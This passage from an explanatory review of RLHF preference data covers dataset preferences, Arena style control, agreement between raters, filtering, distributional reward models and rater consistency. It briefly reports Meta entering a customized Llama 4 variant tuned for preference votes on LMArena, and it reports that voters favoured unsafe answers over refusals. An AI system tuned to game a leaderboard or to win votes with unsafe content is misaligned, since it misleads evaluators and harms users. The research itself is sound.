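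The results behind that average varied widely by dataset. The features recovered 93% of the reward model's improvement on LMArena and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A short list of describable features therefore covers most of what a reward model learns from LMArena's subjective votes, but leaves most of what it learns from HH-RLHF unexplained. This may be partly because the features ignore the prompt. For example, a follow-up question that is useful after a vague request is annoying after a clear one. Letting embedding-based predictions depend on combinations of prompt and answer raised AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, but the average gain across datasets was under 0.01.

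As an independent check, the team used 5,000 choices from Community Alignment with written explanations, which the autoencoder had never seen. GPT-5 judged whether each explanation mentioned any of the four features most active in that pair of answers. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, against 33.3% for four random inactive features. The rate for random features is high, probably because descriptions such as "concrete, practical suggestions" fit many explanations. GPT-5 also counted a match whether the rater had praised or criticised the feature, so the test shows that the features often match what raters noticed, but not that the regression gets the direction of each preference right.

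*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025), an earlier study that used the same approach on six datasets, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what could be predicted about raters' choices. A different method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to propose reasons for individual choices. When Movva and colleagues ran it for comparison, it tended to produce broad principles such as answering "with creativity and clarity". It missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers and for Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text.

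### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish between a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired answers differ, and its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict raters' choices.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the answers varied in different ways. PRISM's answers came from 21 models that differed in whether they engaged with sensitive questions, so its features describe tone and refusal, such as whether an answer gives substantive information about abortion. In Community Alignment, one model wrote the answers to represent diverse values. They were similar in style but differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or raised social justice.

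PRISM's participants and Community Alignment's annotators were choosing between different kinds of answers, so comparing the two lists of preferences can't show how the groups' preferences differ. For example, the lists don't establish that PRISM's participants cared more about neutrality, or that Community Alignment's annotators cared more about practical advice. Developers can find this problem before paying for any ratings, because the autoencoder and the descriptions need only the answers.

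In PRISM, participants seem to have wanted answers that engaged with the question without being partisan. A neutral tone that avoided partisan language raised an answer's win rate by 9 points. Asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points, and refusing to express any opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14.

### Conflicts between datasets

The table gives some of the effects Movva and colleagues report, with length held constant. The last column shows how often the two answers in a pair differed on the feature.

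| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | -31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | -14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | -14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | -14 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
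| Community Alignment | Prose instead of a list | -48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | -34 | 13% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Raters generally favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. To compare the datasets fairly, researchers had a language model check for the same features in 10,000 pairs of answers from each. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it.

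The conflict over refusals matters most for safety. On LMArena, refusing affected the vote more than any other feature. Researchers who read the pairs where this feature was strongest found one model correctly refusing a toxic request and the other often producing unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. By contrast, crowdworkers in HH-RLHF marked down answers that went along with violent or illegal requests.

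The two groups may differ less in their values than this suggests. Some HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to spot harm, while an LMArena voter usually wants a model to carry out the request. The same person could easily reject an answer as a crowdworker and vote for it on LMArena.

Whatever its cause, this conflict is a problem for a developer who trains on both datasets. Standard RLHF cannot represent that two groups judged by different standards, so the contradictory labels may cancel out or push the model in an unexpected direction.

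Movva and colleagues tested whether these votes make a reward model less safe. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and the loser, and retrained a small reward model. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, the model preferred the safe answer 8.9% of the time when trained on the original votes and 46.2% of the time with 1,000 pairs swapped. Guessing would give 25%. Its performance in other areas, including maths and following instructions, did not change significantly.

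This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect. A thousand pairs is a tiny share of the roughly 240,000 votes, before filtering, in the two LMArena releases they drew on. The corrected reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The swap also replaced voters' choices with the researchers' view of what voters should have chosen, so the new labels no longer measure those voters' preferences.

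The same swap moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its chance of winning a previously even match from 50% to 66%. Models that refuse more often had been losing votes because of their refusals.

### Features and values

In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Indifference to the environment seemed an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues therefore looked at the pairs of answers. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer suggested renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

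The annotators were probably rejecting advice that didn't address the question. The researchers' method may have produced some of this advice, since a model that has to write four answers with diverse values will sometimes force a value into a question about clothes. Values may still have influenced the ratings, because the size of the penalty varied with annotators' politics and country.

A reward model trained on these choices could learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even one about energy policy. HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Its crowdworkers marked down uncertain or evasive answers, perhaps because they wanted help where it was possible, but a model trained on their ratings could learn never to express doubt. That would be particularly unfortunate because the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors in assertive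 answers.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for values more directly. They drew up seven categories from research in philosophy and related fields, and five researchers labelled 6,501 HH-RLHF items by hand. In a trial on 200 items, the researchers' agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. About 37% of the items fell under "information seeking" and 31% under "wisdom and knowledge", while justice and human or animal rights made up 3%. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and used it on the whole dataset. The classifier was right in 84% of the 500 classifications they checked across the study's three datasets.

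Little can be learned from the audit about what raters preferred, because the chosen and rejected answers had almost the same distribution of values. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen answers and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights accounted for 1.76% of each. Obi and colleagues worry that this data contains too few examples involving justice or well-being for the models trained on it.

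The method makes this result likely because the two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are identical until the last answer, and the label often depends on the user's question. For example, a request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, whatever the model replies. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each conversation, so it may have missed the final answer in longer ones. The audit therefore mainly describes the choice of prompts, in Movva and colleagues' terms.

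Reading thousands of items uncovered some disturbing choices. In one HH-RLHF item, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the crowdworker chose an answer that suggested redefining "woman" and using the word "Wombo" instead. The crowdworker may not have approved of this answer, because HH-RLHF did not allow ties and the rejected answer could have been worse.

### Length and formatting

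Longer answers tend to win in many preference datasets. They may contain more useful information, or they may only look more thorough. Movva and colleagues therefore held length constant. Without that control, features that simply reflect length appear among the expressed preferences.

LMArena has a further reason to care about length, because a model can climb its leaderboard by writing longer or better-formatted answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

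$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

The four $z$ terms compare the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. For length, $z$ is the difference divided by the total. A gap of 20 tokens is much more noticeable between short answers, so $z$ is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. The fit estimates the $\gamma$ coefficients from the votes, along with the models' scores.

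Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 300, so $z_1$ is 0.33, and the fitted coefficient for length is 1. If the answers have the same formatting and the two models have equal scores, the formula gives A a 58% chance of winning because its answer is longer. Winning 58% of such votes therefore doesn't raise a model's adjusted score above its opponent's.

After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

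Li and colleagues found that length had the largest effect and that formatting mattered much less. Movva and colleagues found a large formatting effect on the same site even with length held constant. Li and colleagues' regression, called style control, includes a score for each model, so it can attribute a strong model's wins to the model. Movva and colleagues' regression doesn't include the model, so if stronger models also use more headings and lists, some of those models' advantage will look like an effect of formatting. Part of Movva and colleagues' data was also more recent.

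Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. When a model explains its reasoning step by step, the answer gets longer and may also get better. Style control could therefore remove some of the credit for better reasoning as well as the credit for length. They propose randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

Style control also corrects only for the features on its list. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) introduced a similar adjustment for sentiment because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. The same month, LMArena found that Meta had entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, described in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion*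 reports that some companies get far more of LMArena's data than others, which makes it easier for them to tailor models to the site's voters.

### Style control since 2025

LMArena, now called Arena, still uses style control. Its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) found that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time, which suggests that voters still favored length and formatting. The effects depend on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that in August 2025 the site made the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula the default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and how long an answer takes to load.

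In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from conversations that had started as ordinary chats with one model before the site turned them into comparisons between two. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias, as it had for length.

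Arena's *Product Changelog* records that since July 2026 the site has also used reward models based on its users' preferences to rank models. A preference for headings and lists could therefore affect a ranking even when nobody has voted on the answers.

That month, Arena also introduced an optional ranking that checks facts directly. Style control is partly a response to the worry that attractive presentation hides errors, but counting headings doesn't show whether an answer contains any. For the new ranking, Arena extracts claims from a sample of answers, and AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the more accurate claims wins the factual comparison, which is weighted at 25%, with users' votes at 75%. As the weight on accuracy increases, most of the models that users like best lose points.

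## How far do raters agree with one another?

The preferences in the previous section are averages over many raters, and an average can be stable even when raters often disagree about individual answers. Published agreement figures for preference datasets range from a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref to 0.890 for HelpSteer3. NVIDIA removed many of the disagreements between HelpSteer3's raters before calculating that figure, though those raters may well have been more consistent too.

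### The published figures

The table covers the main datasets for which agreement between raters is known. The figures for the raters behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). All the kappas use quadratic weights, and the percentages show how often two raters made the same choice.

| Data | What each person gave | Agreement | Source |
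|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, at first collection | Helpfulness score, 0 to 4 | Kappa 0.465 | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, after improvements | Helpfulness score, 0 to 4 | Kappa 0.706 | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, after filtering | Helpfulness score, 0 to 4 | Kappa 0.791 | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | Difference between two helpfulness scores | Kappa 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues |
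| HelpSteer2-Preference, raw | Preference, -3 to +3 | Kappa 0.489 | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after filtering | Preference, -3 to +3 | Kappa 0.878 | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | Preference, -3 to +3 | Kappa 0.890 | Wang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | Slight or significant preference, or a tie | Kappa 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, researchers against crowdworkers | Choice between two answers | About 63% | Bai and colleagues |
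| InstructGPT, raters who supplied training data | Ranking of several answers | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| InstructGPT, a separate group of raters | Ranking of several answers | 77.3% | OpenAI |

The percentages look higher than many of the kappas, but they include agreement by chance. When raters choose between two answers, chance agreement is 50%, so 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of (0.63 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50), or 0.26, and 72.6% corresponds to 0.45. These converted values still aren't directly comparable with the weighted kappas.

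The HH-RLHF figure measures agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers on about 320 comparisons, so it also doesn't show how far crowdworkers agree with one another. The crowdworkers had written the conversations, and the researchers had to guess what they wanted. Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was poor, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

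Agreement on unfiltered HelpSteer2 preferences differed with the form of the question. Kappa was 0.389 when Zhang and colleagues subtracted one helpfulness score from the other, and 0.489 when NVIDIA asked raters directly which answer they preferred. Subtraction combines the errors in two scores, which would lower agreement. The direct question also had no option for a tie. This pushed raters away from the middle of the scale, which tends to raise kappa. The two calculations may not cover the same annotations, so the gap is only weak evidence that comparisons are more reliable than scores.

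Contractors can also train their raters to use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's raters mostly gave clear preferences, while raters from a company called Translated more often chose "slightly better". Kappa was about 0.90 for Scale AI's raters and 0.857 for Translated's. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have encouraged stronger judgments, though Translated's raters also worked on different prompts, in languages other than English.

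Agreement is also low in newer data. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well AI assistants respected users' control over their own decisions. Krippendorff's alpha between each person and the average of the others was only 0.320.

### How filtering raises agreement

HelpSteer2's kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706, partly because raters agreed more after NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the request is unclear. The rest of the rise came from choosing which judgments to keep.

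Three raters first scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored it, and NVIDIA kept the three closest scores, as it later did for HelpSteer3. Scale AI also removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others or seemed untrustworthy. Finally, NVIDIA dropped any pair of answers if the raters' remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.791. Across all stages, about half of the annotations were excluded from the public dataset.

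Suppose the first three raters score an answer 0, 3 and 3. The gap is three points, so two more people score it, giving 1 and 4. Keeping only the closest three scores (3, 3 and 4) raises the average from 2.2 to 3.33, and the released data doesn't show that two of the five raters thought the answer was poor.

This rule can make raters seem to agree when they don't. If five people scored every answer by picking a number from 0 to 4 at random, their true kappa would be zero, but keeping only the three closest scores for each answer would produce a kappa of about 0.8. The effect on HelpSteer2 was smaller because its raters were not guessing and most answers had only three raters. Still, 0.791 measures agreement only among the scores NVIDIA kept, and a new group of raters scoring the same answers would probably agree less.

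In the last step, NVIDIA filtered on helpfulness alone, which raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, but by only 0.012 for verbosity and 0.011 for complexity. Raters scored helpfulness and correctness almost identically.

HelpSteer2-Preference provides a cleaner test because Wang and colleagues calculated kappa before and after filtering one set of judgments, so any change came from the filtering. Applying the same rule to preferences raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. In their example, four raters chose -3, -1, 2 and 3. The closest three, -1, 2 and 3, span four points, so the pair is removed. The team then removed pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, such as -1, -1 and 1, which raised kappa to 0.878.

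NVIDIA filtered the data on the grounds that noisy labels can confuse a reward model about what earns a high score. Its results give this some support. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 got 88.8% on RewardBench, while the same base model got 66.1% when trained on the first HelpSteer and 73.9% on HH-RLHF. But these datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of filtering. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can also disagree because of personal preference, and say they chose the two-point limit as a compromise.

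### Why raters disagree

Filtering can remove mistakes or legitimate opinions, depending on why raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues investigated the reasons in *Diverging Preferences*, using every individual judgment from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those NVIDIA had discarded. Three of the researchers had helped build HelpSteer2.

A pair of answers counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

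The team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Whether "Pretend you are a postgresql server" asks for a description or a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
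| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to make an explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest physical ways to discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
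| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of challenging a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Raters prefer longer answers on average, but they differ in how much detail they want. HelpSteer2 had almost no disagreements about safety, probably because most of its prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. MultiPref included prompts from HH-RLHF that people had written to provoke harmful answers.

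Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preference, not rater error. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24% of disagreements, because raters missed them or judged them differently. The researchers inferred all these causes from the answers without asking the raters. If one answer is much longer, a researcher can reasonably label the dispute "verbosity", but a rater may still have chosen carelessly. The three researchers agreed moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Their analysis shows that most disputes had a sensible explanation, so it is risky to treat the minority view as a mistake, but it doesn't directly estimate how often raters were careless.

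### Reward models and contested answers

Researchers usually train reward models on the majority's choice or the average score, neither of which shows whether raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects the scores that reward models give by training models on each dataset and checking them on 500 held-out pairs.

One model, trained by regression on HelpSteer2's averaged scores, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most called it a tie. When raters disagreed on the winner, the average gap was 1.22 points, and it was 1.34 when each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. A language model trained on this model's scores would therefore learn to favour one side of a dispute almost as strongly as it favours an answer that raters agree is better.

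Standard reward models trained on every individual judgment still could not distinguish disagreement among raters from indifference. They give each answer a single score, and two answers can get the same score either because everyone finds them equally good or because half the raters strongly prefer each one, even though these situations call for different behaviour.

The team's solution was a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. It outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is larger when people are likely to disagree. The difference between two answers then follows a normal distribution:

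$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

A rater who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other, and the correlation $\rho$ accounts for this. In training, the team set $\rho$ according to how many raters called the pair a tie. A difference between -0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the model so that the predicted share of raters in each category is as close as possible to the actual share.

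Suppose two pairs of answers both have a mean difference of zero, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4 for the first pair and 2 for the second. The model predicts that 79% of raters will call the first pair a tie and almost nobody will significantly prefer either answer. For the second pair, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer one answer and another 23% will significantly prefer the other.

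For HelpSteer2, the team also trained a model to predict how raters' scores for an answer would be spread across the five-point scale. The table shows how often each method picks the answer a rater chose and how well it identifies contested pairs. The second measure is AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a strongly contested pair as more divisive than one raters agreed on. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

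| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Spread over five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The standard models were slightly worse than guessing at identifying contested pairs. The model with a mean and standard deviation did better without losing accuracy. Its AUC of about 0.6 is still low, so it would misjudge many individual pairs. It is more useful for finding groups of prompts worth checking by hand.

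Zhang and colleagues used the five-score model this way on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' requests. Of the 50 prompts the five-score model rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight had unclear requests. In six of these, one system asked the user to clarify, and that system lost five times. A developer whose model refuses or asks questions as a matter of policy would lose marks on prompts where people disagree.

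Later researchers have also tried to predict disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the majority label with the share of raters who prefer each answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language models to predict the full spread of human judgments.

### Differences between groups of raters

If disagreements reflect people's views, the results may depend on whom a developer hires. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts (people with a graduate degree in a relevant field) judged every pair, so the two groups can be compared directly. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

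Not all of this disagreement reflects a difference between experts and crowdworkers. Two experts judging the same pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, so two separate teams of two experts would also sometimes reach opposite conclusions. However, Jha's selection left out the pairs that people disagreed about most.

The choice of group shifted the six models' win rates in MultiPref by around two percentage points but did not change their ranking, because most of the individual differences cancelled out. Jha estimates that in a ranking of ten evenly spaced models, a shift of this size would move at least one model 86% of the time. A ranking can therefore stay the same despite disagreements that affect a reward model, which learns from each pair.

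Judgments of safety can differ much more. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a diverse group of Americans judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The team removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 who had each judged every conversation. Their majority verdict differed from that of Google's safety experts on 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse.

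Random errors by individual raters are unlikely to change the majority verdict of 104 people, so they can't explain much of the gap between that verdict and the experts'. The experts, who write the rating guidelines, may notice risks that others miss or apply a stricter standard. Majority voting also hides large minorities. If 45 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe, the majority verdict is still "safe".

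It is harder to say which personal characteristics matter. Agreement among DICES raters of the same ethnic group varied by group, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard reliability measure, while white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most common answer. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that ethnicity predicted safety ratings only in combination with other factors, such as gender. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

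For general preferences, PRISM found that a model's rank depended on where participants lived. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Participants wrote their own prompts, so some of these differences could reflect what they asked about. Kirk and colleagues therefore also compared responses to near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked, and found that preferences still differed. Even the most popular model among US participants had at most a 45% chance of being someone's favourite out of four.

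For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. Participants chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have tested the models on different things. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so benefits if developers want more representative samples.

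Other studies have found smaller differences. For InstructGPT, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for raters in the training data. But OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors was far less varied than PRISM's participants. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 people choose between actions in everyday situations and found that demographic groups favoured traits at similar rates, although groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular situations.

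Group averages are also weak predictors of any one person's ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict individual raters' judgments. The models were usually more accurate when the data showed which person gave each rating than when it showed the rater's age, gender and similar details. Recruiting a balanced group helps to include different views, but developers also need to keep each person's ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how to treat disagreement in training data, recommends both.

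### How pay and monitoring affect quality

Some disagreement comes from tired, careless or untrained raters, and clear instructions and regular checks can reduce it. When researchers built BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful and harmless answers, vague criteria caused so many disputes that much of the early data was unusable. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that more detailed criteria raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. The team accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%, and over two months it rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. These checks compared the raters with the researchers, so the rise may mean that the raters became more accurate or that they learned what the researchers wanted.

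Checking raters against an expert works badly when both answers are reasonable. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who pays attention to some comparisons and chooses at random on the rest. If 60% of careful people prefer answer A, and the expert is also 60% likely to pick it, a fully careful rater will match the expert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A rater who always chooses at random will match 50% of the time. If both 60% figures rise to 95%, the careful rater will match 90.5% of the time, which makes the random rater easy to identify.

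In three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues studied, including HelpSteer, many comparisons were close, so even an ideal test would have needed to check 100 to 500 judgments per rater to identify inattentive people with reasonable confidence. A company that can pay experts to check that many judgments could pay them to do the rating instead.

Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some comparisons twice. A careful rater should usually repeat their choice, even if an expert would disagree with it, while someone choosing at random will repeat it only half the time. In their calculations, this method often needed fewer checks than comparing raters' choices with an expert's. But a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading it would also pass this test.

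A company can give less weight to raters who seem unreliable instead of deleting all their work. *RE-PO* (2025) does this by estimating each MultiPref rater's reliability during training. It found a reliable majority and a sizeable minority with low weights. Such methods can still mistake an unusual opinion for poor work. There may also be no natural cutoff, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters' inconsistency varied gradually, with no separate group of bad raters.

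Pay can give raters a reason to be careful, but a company can observe their effort only through an imperfect check. Liu and colleagues compared a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the measured agreement rate. They calculated how far each falls short of what the company could achieve if it saw effort directly. With four times as many checks, the shortfall drops to about a quarter under steadily rising pay but only to about half under a fixed bonus. These results come from a mathematical model and simulations, so they don't show how real raters would respond. Steadily rising pay also gives raters a stronger reason to work out what the check rewards. If the check is an expert's opinion, they can earn more by guessing the expert's taste than by giving their own opinion.

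## Does the same rater give the same judgment twice?

Two raters may disagree because they hold different opinions or because one of them has no settled opinion. How often they agree doesn't show which. Suppose two people compare the same 100 pairs of answers and pick the same winner in 70. They may have firm tastes that differ on the other 30 pairs. Or they may share the same tastes but apply them inconsistently, each picking the answer they usually favour only about 82% of the time. They would then also agree on about 70% of pairs (0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18). To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to show them the pairs again. People with firm tastes would repeat every choice, while inconsistent raters would repeat about 70%.

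Most public preference datasets can't show whether raters are consistent, because people rarely rate the same answer twice. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found two that come close, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't express a preference at all, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine them.

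### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues barely correlated. Many of them seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a great deal when "I don't know" is an option. Raters who have to choose between two responses usually don't have that option.

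In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem, which is that people often don't have a preference ready to report, so they construct one when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. This would explain why someone may choose A over B but give B the higher score, and why people react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which describe the same fact.

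A constructed preference still contains some information. Someone who picks answer A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. Collecting more non-attitudes doesn't help, because they contain no information.

Repeated ratings also can't show whether raters understand a criterion differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive, yet both could repeat their own scores exactly.

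### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues used an embedding model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, and the team had to accept looser matches. There, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

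The team then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical. The scores within each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. They read all 44 pairs and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Likely reason for the gap | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | There was no preference to report | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
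| Constructed preference | The rater had different considerations in mind | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater was confused or not reading | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | The rater had a real view that was still forming | 1 | A reply agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 |

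This breakdown doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, since the team classified only cases it had already selected for their large gaps. The categories also depend on the researchers' view of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about such content. The team classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as support for their categories, but their coding rules made it likely. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

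The scores may come from a single occasion. PRISM's participants completed the whole task in 70 minutes on average. After the opening prompt, they rated two answers at a time from the same model. Kirk and colleagues note that these were more alike than answers from different models, and some may have been identical. A person who gives different scores to two identical replies shown side by side may have assumed they were supposed to rank them, rather than changed their mind.

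Another weakness of the 19.9% figure is that it includes pairs that don't show inconsistency. Nearly all of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In most of the others, one person gave different scores to different answers, as the task required.

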